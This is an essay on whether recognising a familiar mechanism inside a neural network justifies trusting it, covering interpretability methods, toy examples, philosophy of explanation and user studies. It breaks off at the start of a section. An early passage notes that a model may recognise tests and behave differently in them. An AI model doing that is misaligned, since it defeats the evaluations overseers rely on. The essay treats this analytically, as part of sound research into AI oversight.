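# Trusting an AI model because a mechanism found inside it looks familiar

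## The inference from a familiar mechanism to trust

Engineers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure rather than writing the program line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, but the engineers do not know what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by tracing the model's mechanism, which is the internal process that turns an input into an output.

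Models sometimes use strategies that people use themselves. For example, a model might add numbers by carrying digits, or pick the right name to finish a sentence by ruling out the name that occurs twice. A mechanism that people can describe in such terms is a recognised mechanism. Finding one can be reassuring, meaning that it makes someone more confident that the model will behave well on inputs nobody has examined yet. Whether recognition justifies that confidence depends on a series of inferences that people usually make all at once.

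### Why look inside at all

Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody tries. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so testing a model's addition on all of them would take about 26 years at a thousand pairs per second. A chatbot has far more possible inputs, because it accepts any text. The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that, because exhaustive testing is often infeasible, people also need an account of how a system's parts work together, from which they can anticipate what it will do in new situations. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out.

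There are also failures that more testing of the same kind would miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can produce the same outputs while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails in other situations. A model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

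The essay *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but objects that the argument for looking inside models doesn't hold interpretability to the same scrutiny, even though its best tools also make errors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work likely to help safety within 18 months. For now, the mechanisms researchers find will therefore mostly cover only parts of a model, and the practical question is how much trust in the model they can justify.

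### A program that carries

Suppose a small neural network adds two whole numbers using two routines. The first adds the way schoolchildren do, working from the right, writing down the last digit of each column's total and carrying 1 to the next column when the total reaches ten. The second takes over only when both numbers end in the same four digits, and it adds each column without carrying. The network correctly returns 125 for 58 + 67, but for 314,159 + 224,159 it returns 538,208 instead of 538,318.

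Researchers who open this network see large arrays of numbers rather than two routines, and have to work out which parts do what. If the network is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, it has components called attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others. One head might copy the 8 and the 7 of 58 + 67 to the position where the network writes the last digit of the answer.

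Researchers use other tools to look for information in the network's activity. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have matched to a concept and labelled, such as one that appears whenever the units column reaches ten. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the activity, such as whether a carry is due during a sum. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity as a few labelled features at a time. On 58 + 67, it might reduce several hundred numbers to "units column reaches ten" and "second number is odd".

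A probe can detect information that the program never uses, so researchers also intervene. Ablation means disabling a component to see how the output changes. If researchers disable the carry detector for the units column, the program returns 115 for 58 + 67 instead of 125. Activation patching means copying activity from one run into another to test its effects. If researchers copy the detector's activity from 58 + 67 into a run on 51 + 62, the program returns 123 instead of 113, because the copied activity adds a carry to the tens column although 1 + 2 produces none.

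The heads that gather the digits, the detectors, and the connections that carry the 1 to the left together form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that researchers think performs one task. Three more terms describe how good a circuit is as an explanation.

- Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or the circuit it describes, matches what the full model does. "It carries" is faithful for 58 + 67 and unfaithful for 314,159 + 224,159.
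- Inputs are in distribution when they resemble those on which the model trained or on which researchers tested the explanation, and out of distribution when they do not. For an explanation tested on two-digit sums, 47 + 85 is in distribution and a six-digit sum is out of it.
- Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. On pairs of six-digit numbers picked at random, carrying accounts for 9,999 sums in 10,000.

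That last figure depends on who uses the program. A bookkeeper who uses it only to double five-digit amounts will always enter numbers with matching endings, so the carrying routine will never run.

### From the circuit to trust

The inference from finding the carrying circuit to trusting the program has six steps, and each needs support that the previous one does not provide.

1. *A component matters for the behaviour.* Researchers disable the detector and sums go wrong. But disabling a part also sends the rest of the network activity that may never occur in normal use, and the errors could come from that disruption. The opposite mistake is possible as well, since a backup pathway can hide the importance of the part that researchers removed. Patching gives better evidence here. The answer 123 is the particular error that a stray carry would cause, and random damage would be unlikely to produce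 it.

2. *People recognise its strategy.* They look at the detector and see carrying. Yet a different description may fit equally well. The units column reaches ten exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than the last digit of the first number, so a detector of "column reaches ten" and a detector of "answer digit is smaller" would respond to the same sums without exception. These are different procedures, and people will tend to report the one they learned at school. There may also be no good description to report: Barez and colleagues allow for concepts inside a network that have no natural human counterpart.

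3. *The strategy is how the model does the task.* A circuit can matter, and people can describe it correctly, while it does only part of the work. Another version of the program might carry in the two rightmost columns and estimate the leading digits from the rough size of the numbers. Disabling the units detector would damage its sums just the same. To rule this out researchers need to show that the circuit is sufficient as well as necessary, which they do by replacing the activity everywhere else with activity from a different input and checking that the behaviour survives.

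4. *The same strategy operates on other inputs.* There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Researchers could run them all, find every answer correct and trace carrying in each, and they would still have no direct evidence about six-digit sums. What fills the gap is their knowledge that carrying works for numbers of any length. That is true of the rule taught in schools. The network may hold a version that stops after three columns, and the conditions under which a mechanism seen in one place supports a prediction in another need a theory of their own.

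5. *No other process bears on the behaviour.* The second routine breaks this step and leaves the earlier ones standing. The detector does matter, the strategy is carrying, it does the sums that researchers examined, and it works on nearly all six-digit numbers too. A tester who tries 1,000 random six-digit pairs has about a 90% chance of never setting off the second routine, and with 10,000 pairs the chance is still about 37%. Setting it off may not be enough either, because dropped carries do no harm when no column reaches ten. Finding one routine is evidence that it exists, while the claim that there is no other is an absence claim, which depends on how thoroughly somebody has searched.

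6. *So the model deserves trust.* Trust to do what? Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to some contract, which people should state, and that the contract holds only in a context. Their example is a medical classifier that performs well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with infrequent features, although the contract looks the same in both cases. A complete account of how the program adds would also leave other contracts untouched, such as keeping the bookkeeper's figures private. And familiar does not mean good. People recognise guessing and cheating as readily as they recognise carrying.

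Researchers usually test a circuit with ablation and patching, which mainly show whether it matters and whether it does the task. These experiments provide much less evidence about inputs outside the test set or processes outside the circuit. For these inputs and processes, people are most likely to rely on a strategy's familiarity instead of evidence, because someone who already knows how carrying works in any addition problem feels little need to check the model.

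### Familiar, faithful and predictive

Recognizing a mechanism feels like understanding partly because people confuse three properties of an explanation. An explanation can be familiar to people, faithful to the model, or able to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. For a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge may mistake it for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the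 model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

Recognizing a familiar mechanism in a circuit is therefore useful in a more limited way, because it suggests experiments. If part of the circuit looks like carrying, a researcher can patch the detector and check whether the model outputs 123, as expected. The result provides evidence that the resemblance alone did not.

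An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighting does not reflect how the model reached its output. Four explanations of the adding program show the same gap between usefulness and faithfulness.

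| Explanation | Familiar | Faithful | Predicts new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries | Yes | Except when endings match | Wrong on some sums with matching endings |
| It gives the right answer | Yes | Describes no process | Wrong on the same sums |
| The full list of the network's numbers | No | Completely | Only if someone runs the program |
| It carries, but drops the carries when endings match | Partly | Yes | Yes |

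The first two rows make identical predictions, so outputs alone give no reason to prefer "it carries" to "it gives the right answer". "It carries" also makes a claim about the process, which needs evidence from inside the network. The list of numbers in the third row is as faithful as an explanation can be, but nobody could use it to predict a sum without doing the whole computation.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg infer that there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the model. They suggest that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or in a given region of inputs. "It carries" is easily faithful enough for numbers of up to three digits. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers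 rely on proxies, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

Trust ultimately requires being able to predict how the model will behave. According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, trusting that a model is correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, and an explanation can supply those patterns without changing the model's accuracy. Two people might use the same adding program, one having seen only the carrying circuit and the other knowing about both routines. The second person thinks less of the program but can use it better, accepting its answers on ordinary sums and checking by hand whenever the last four digits match.

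## Theory: when a known mechanism supports a prediction elsewhere

A user who knows about both routines in the adding program can predict which sums it will get wrong. People who look inside a model hope to predict, in the same way, what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. There are good arguments that a known mechanism can support such predictions, but they depend on conditions that can't be confirmed just by recognising the mechanism.

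### The case for reassurance

Engineers predict from mechanisms all the time. Someone who knows how a bridge carries a lorry's weight through its cables to its towers can work out how the bridge would respond to a heavier lorry, even if no lorry that heavy has ever crossed. This knowledge is a better guide than a record of a thousand safe crossings by lighter lorries.

A further argument about neural networks is that training can favour a general rule over a long list of memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defends reading some circuits as evidence of understanding. It uses the term "principled understanding" for cases where a model stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them.

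Their main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, or addition on a loop, as on a clock face. On a loop of 113 numbers, 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps around to 13. The training data contained some of the possible sums with their answers, but not the rule. The network soon got every training sum right while still failing on other sums, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on sums outside that data rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking.

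Nanda and colleagues then traced the method. The network turns each number into an angle, so that 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn, and adds the two angles using the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by how close its angle is to the combined angle. On a single circle, the score for *a* + *b* is cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles, with the angle growing at a different rate on each, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

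This is close to the best case for reassurance. The rule covers every pair of numbers on the loop, so anyone who knows the network follows it can predict the answers to sums outside the training data. That support comes from the rule's generality and has little to do with familiarity, since few people add with sines and cosines. Researchers also know what pushed the network towards the rule. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large values of the numbers that training adjusts, which discourages storing thousands of separate answers. Without that penalty, the networks did not consistently make the jump. However, the example is unusually easy to check because there are only 12,769 ordered pairs, and a tester could try them all in 13 seconds at a thousand per second.

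Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a more general argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network does well on unseen data to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data, and that a system with regularities can be described more briefly than by listing everything it does. The network's computation is then an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately conjecture that people could understand this explanation, and consider mechanistic interpretability intractable otherwise. They also accept that some models memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

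They argue that a network that handles new inputs well probably contains some general method. Someone reassured by a familiar mechanism makes the reverse inference, from the method to good behaviour, and the grokking experiment shows how this can fail. At several points in training, Nanda and colleagues disabled the addition circuit to test memorisation alone, then disabled everything else to test the circuit alone. The general method had formed before the network became accurate on unseen sums, and accuracy peaked only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Someone who examined the network in between would have found a correct, general method inside a model that still got new sums wrong.

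### How much a find should raise confidence

A mechanism is evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere only if it is more common in models that do so than in models that do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after the find = odds before × (share of good models with the mechanism ÷ share of bad models with it)

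In this example with invented figures, a model is good if it will behave well on inputs nobody has examined, and bad otherwise. Suppose an auditor is initially 50% confident that a model is good. If the mechanism appears in 90% of good models and 60% of bad ones, finding it multiplies the odds that the model is good by 1.5 and raises the auditor's confidence to 60%. If it appears in 90% of good models but only 5% of bad ones, finding it multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the confidence to about 95%. The mechanism could look exactly the same to the auditor in both cases.

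| Confidence before | Good models with the mechanism | Bad models with it | Confidence if the auditor finds it | Confidence if a reliable search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 60% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.01 |

In the first row, finding the mechanism helps only a little, but failing to find it is a serious warning. When most models share a mechanism, an auditor may learn more from its absence than from its presence, provided that the search would have found it if it were there.

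The share of bad models that contain the mechanism matters most, and it depends on which bad models the auditor is worried about. A carrying circuit is good evidence that an adder has not simply memorised a table of sums, because few such adders would contain one. But it is no evidence against a second routine like the adding program's, because that program also contains a complete carrying circuit. Finding more of the same circuit adds little evidence, because an adder with a carry detector for the units column would very probably have one for the tens column, whether or not it also had a faulty second routine.

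Auditors will rarely have such figures for a real model. To estimate them, researchers would need to search for the mechanism in each of many models whose behaviour elsewhere they already knew.

### The assumption that models fail as people do

Without such figures, judging a network by experience with people assumes that a model which succeeds by the same method as people also fails in the same ways. A pupil who carries correctly in three columns can usually carry in six. Pupils forget carries and misalign columns, but almost none who know the method stop carrying because both numbers end in the same four digits. Seeing a pupil use the method can therefore justify a large rise in confidence, like the one to 0.95.

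Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider this assumption for exams and other behavioural tests. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the misunderstandings that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

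In their notation, *F*ₕ is the set of ways people interpret a concept, and *F*ₗ is the set of ways language models might interpret it. Anyone whose interpretation belongs to *F*ₕ and who answers every keystone question correctly must have the right interpretation. The same is true of a model if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people do not, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. This is called potemkin understanding, after the story of Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

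Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misjudged whether an example fitted more than a quarter of the time, and they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, used words that did not rhyme when it tried to follow the scheme, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. A longer keystone, with several correct judgements as well as a definition, improved the results only modestly.

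The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The claim that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes rests on a qualitative look at the errors. But the argument about *F*ₕ and *F*ₗ does not depend on the rates, and it applies to circuits as well as answers. Carrying correctly is close to a keystone for pupils, but it would be one for networks only if networks that carry did not fail in ways that pupils don't.

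Beckmann and Queloz defend the view that circuits can amount to understanding, but they still describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops for a task. Several usually run in parallel, and cruder ones sometimes override a good circuit. A model can therefore contain a circuit that works just as a person would and still fail in ways no person would.

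### Many explanations for one network

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor knows the mechanism is present. In practice, the auditor relies on a detection method, which may also give a positive result when the mechanism is absent. Suppose the mechanism is present in 90% of good models and 5% of bad ones. The method detects it whenever it is present, but also gives a positive result for half of the models that lack it. It will then give a positive result for 95% of good models and 52.5% of bad ones, so a positive result raises the auditor's confidence that a model is good from 0.50 to only 0.64. If the method gave a positive result for every model, the auditor's confidence would not rise at all.

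Many incompatible explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests of a mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several recognisable ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and return 1 if either is true.

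Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and then for ways to read the units in each part as logical operations. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, yet it contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid readings per circuit. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps of each might happen. When they tested these candidates with interventions, 159 matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

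Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four operations made little further difference. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

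These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They also tried a larger network, which told handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests size by itself doesn't remove the problem, although that network is still far simpler than a modern chatbot.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique so long as it helps people predict and control the model. This works well for inputs like those already tested, where all the successful explanations agree, but they may disagree on other inputs. For example, "the model carries in every column" and "the model carries out of only the first three columns from the right" give the same answer to every two-digit sum. For 14,731 + 27,846, the first predicts 42,577 and the second 32,577, so trying that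 sum next would help decide between them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why researchers can be left with rival explanations of a behaviour. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to decide between the explanations. Researchers can respond by restricting which explanations they accept, for example by requiring them to be simple. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Researchers can address this with more targeted interventions. The difference matters for trust because a researcher who prefers simple explanations could ignore a second pathway that behaves differently on new inputs.

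### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who look for a familiar algorithm in a network must also decide how freely they may interpret the network's activity. Many use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more complicated system. The basic test is to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and see whether the two outputs still agree. Identifying the corresponding change requires a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's values. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can pick out directions in the activity but cannot bend or fold it.

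Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. There are five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as pieces of text do.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
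- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since every input produces different activity in the network, the map can identify the input, assign the intermediate value the algorithm would have had, and translate any change in that value back into activity that gives the required output. The network needs no part that corresponds to the algorithm in any ordinary sense.

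Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this happens in practice. They trained a small network to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms matched the network much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the computation takes place. With flexible maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers that had suggested a location disappeared.

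Sutter and colleagues then studied small language models on the task of picking the right name to finish a sentence. Flexible maps could align an algorithm for this task with models too small to have learned it, and even with untrained networks. But the maps failed on names outside the set used to fit them. A map that works only on the names used to fit it gives no grounds for predicting what the model will do with others.

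The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a realistic amount of data. For one algorithm in the pair-comparison task, even the flexible maps did no better than about 50%. Real networks can also break some of the theorem's assumptions. During training, linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter language model's actual ability more closely than flexible ones did. This makes linear maps look like the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. A successful match is therefore weak evidence until an auditor knows how flexible the map was and whether it worked on inputs not used to fit it.

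### When an implemented algorithm predicts

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the theory. The paper accepts the theorem and compares it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that loose definitions of computation make it trivially easy for a physical system to count as computing. It answers that people often confuse implementing an algorithm with being explained by it. A network may implement an algorithm, in the minimal sense that some map lets people control the network through the algorithm's variables, even if the algorithm doesn't explain the network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do on new inputs.

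Their example is a child who looks at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child judges each pair and then compares the two judgements, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference, as long as the child can tell up from down and use that in the same judgement. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent "same" represented at best sameness within some narrower range, such as faces.

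A prediction elsewhere therefore requires the system to process new inputs with the same procedure. Geiger and colleagues consider this more likely when the algorithm's variables correspond to something native to how the network works, and unlikely when researchers had to contrive a map to find them. This is one reason to prefer linear maps, although they expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks. They also defend the search for simple algorithms because people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour compact solutions, which makes a simple, general algorithm a reasonable first guess.

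A finding about a model may not hold after further training. Knowing what a network computes today isn't enough to predict how training on new data will change it, so Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers also need to understand how it learns.

### Carrying a mechanism into a new setting

Medical researchers study a substance in rats to predict its effects in people. Knowing the mechanism in rats helps only if the mechanism works the same way in people, but researchers who already knew how it worked in people would not need the rat study. Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) discusses this problem as the extrapolator's circle. Philosophers of science knew of the problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

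Steel's solution is to compare the two settings only where they are likely to differ in ways that affect the result. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. Researchers can compare the steps each species uses to process the toxin and find reasons to treat rats as the better guide to humans. This requires some knowledge of human biology, but not a complete account of how the toxin acts in people.

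Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson are more cautious in *Problems with Using Mechanisms to Solve the Problem of Extrapolation* (2013). Besides the circle, they point out that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, that it may not apply outside the controlled conditions in which researchers obtained it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. For example, doctors once gave certain drugs to patients who had had heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. Two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as expected but also had other effects, and in a large trial reported in 1989, patients taking them died more often than patients on a placebo.

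Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers can read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they edit that activity, its moves change to suit the edited board. But near the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on this internal board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts take over once few moves remain. If so, evidence from the middle of the game would support the wrong prediction about how the model works near the end.

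Unlike doctors, researchers can run a network on the new input and look inside while it works. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use this to predict whether a model's answer is correct. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The known mechanism compares the price with each amount. Changing the dollar sign to a lira sign doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the model less accurate.

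To judge an answer about lira, Huang and colleagues copy the activity that should hold the result of these comparisons into runs on ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. If the copied activity reliably makes the model give the answer it gave about lira, that answer probably came through the known mechanism, and they predict that it is right. If not, some other process may have produced it. Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, by 13.84% over earlier methods.

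This is good evidence that a mechanism found on familiar inputs can help with unfamiliar ones, but the method checks whether the mechanism is at work on each new input rather than assuming it is. It also requires a set of questions with verified answers, and it applies to variants of a task that follow the same rule. An auditor approving a model in advance cannot run the check on inputs the model has not yet received. For those, Steel's approach suggests looking for places where new inputs are most likely to be processed differently. In the adding program, that would mean testing longer numbers to see whether each extra column has its own carry detector and whether any component idle on short sums becomes active on long ones.

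## Experiments on people: what explanations do to confidence

People will only make the effort to check whether the adding program handles longer numbers if they doubt that they already understand the program. Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice gaps in their understanding of how things work. Computer scientists have since run similar experiments with explanations of AI systems, although few of these experiments used anything like a circuit.

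### Why an explanation feels complete

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, then to write out how the devices work. When people rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. One suspected cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they know how it works. Researchers' labels for features could have the same effect. The label "units column reaches ten" identifies a part of the adding program, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

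Producing an explanation can also raise confidence. Derek Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) covers experiments in which people explained why a hypothesis might be true and then became more confident that it was. Koehler argues that people must temporarily treat a hypothesis as true to explain it, and that this affects how they read the evidence and what they look for next. A researcher who works out how some attention heads could be carrying digits does much the same thing.

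C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) argues that people can't investigate everything, so they treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. This usually saves time, but the feeling can come from something other than understanding, and then people stop thinking too early. The argument is philosophical, and its main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic measurements rather than neural networks.

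*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for the illusion of explanatory depth with a system that predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. In an online study, 107 people first studied its predictions without explanations and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. Their average rating rose to 4.75 after they saw tables whose coloured cells showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

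The participants next wrote down how they thought the system worked and answered eight questions about what it would predict. Neither task changed their ratings much. But when they saw how they had done, the average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. In a separate study with a moderator present, the average rating among 40 people fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to write down how the system worked.

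The experiment had no control group that answered the eight questions without first seeing the coloured cells, so it can't show whether the cells improved people's predictions. The online participants stayed confident while making mostly wrong predictions, and reconsidered only when they saw the correct answers.

### Explanations that leave out the problem

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could persuade people to trust a program they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions which facts a program advising judges on bail should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and objected most to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a program that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted.

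They also produced three explanations of the program, each a short set of rules that matched its decisions 97% to 99% of the time. Some of these rules did not mention race or gender, but could still match the decisions because other facts about the defendants were correlated with race and gender.

Forty-one of the students saw either the program's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it. The table shows the share who said yes.

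| | Race and gender shown | Race and gender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jail terms and missed court dates left out | 9.1% (the real rules) | 70% |
| Jail terms and missed court dates shown | 10% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender had a large effect, even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. Including the facts the students wanted made little difference. With about ten students in each group, the gap between 70% and 88% is about two people. Six other students used an interactive tool that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the program.

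The students could not have spotted the problem in the explanations they saw. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested explanations with visible flaws. They recruited 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants also saw a model's guess, and some of these saw a heat map that supposedly marked the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the model. The accurate maps highlighted areas such as the eyes. A second set of maps came from a different model, which had learned to rely on the background, and a third set highlighted random patches away from the face. The model guesses shown all came from the same good model.

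Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the model's guess. Neither maps from another model nor random maps significantly reduced it. Participants rated the accurate maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.05 for those from the other model and 4.71 for the random ones. Random maps could still have had a modest effect, as the results are compatible with them moving people's answers up to about 1.5 years further from the model's guess.

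Some participants did notice the flaws. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed its guesses anyway, because the ages sounded mostly right. Judging a model by its answers is sensible when they are easy to check. But when people have to decide whether to trust a model on inputs nobody has tried, they have no answers to check and must rely more on the explanation.

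More recent experiments have used explanations written by language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and false trust was lowest among those who saw points both for and against an answer. This fits Koehler's account, because considering the case against an answer makes it harder to treat the answer as true. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two other studies from the same year in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

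### Rules that are readable and true

People can also misjudge a system when they have a complete and accurate description of it. Engineers sometimes use signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times, to describe what a robot is allowed to do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common claim that people can read such rules and check whether a system is safe. They first reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people other than the authors.

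They then asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They received a bonus for each correct answer but were right only 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

People erred towards approving the rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found one. But the rules guarantee a win only if every plan they allow wins. Someone makes a similar mistake if they find a carrying circuit in a program and conclude that the program adds correctly without looking for a second routine.

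Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as decision trees and as indented English. Participants tended to prefer the English, but were no better at checking it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Overall accuracy was higher, at 65%, but people who received the teaching, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who received none, so the higher score is not evidence that the teaching worked.

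An explanation of a neural network may be unfaithful, and people may also draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful one. Only the second problem was present in the capture-the-flag experiments, and it alone made people wrong about half the time in the first study and a third of the time in the second.

### A display of a chatbot's internal traits

An experiment at the MIT Media Lab is closer to mechanistic interpretability because the explanation came from a model's internal activity. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built an interface for people designing their own chatbots. It predicted how strongly a chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users).

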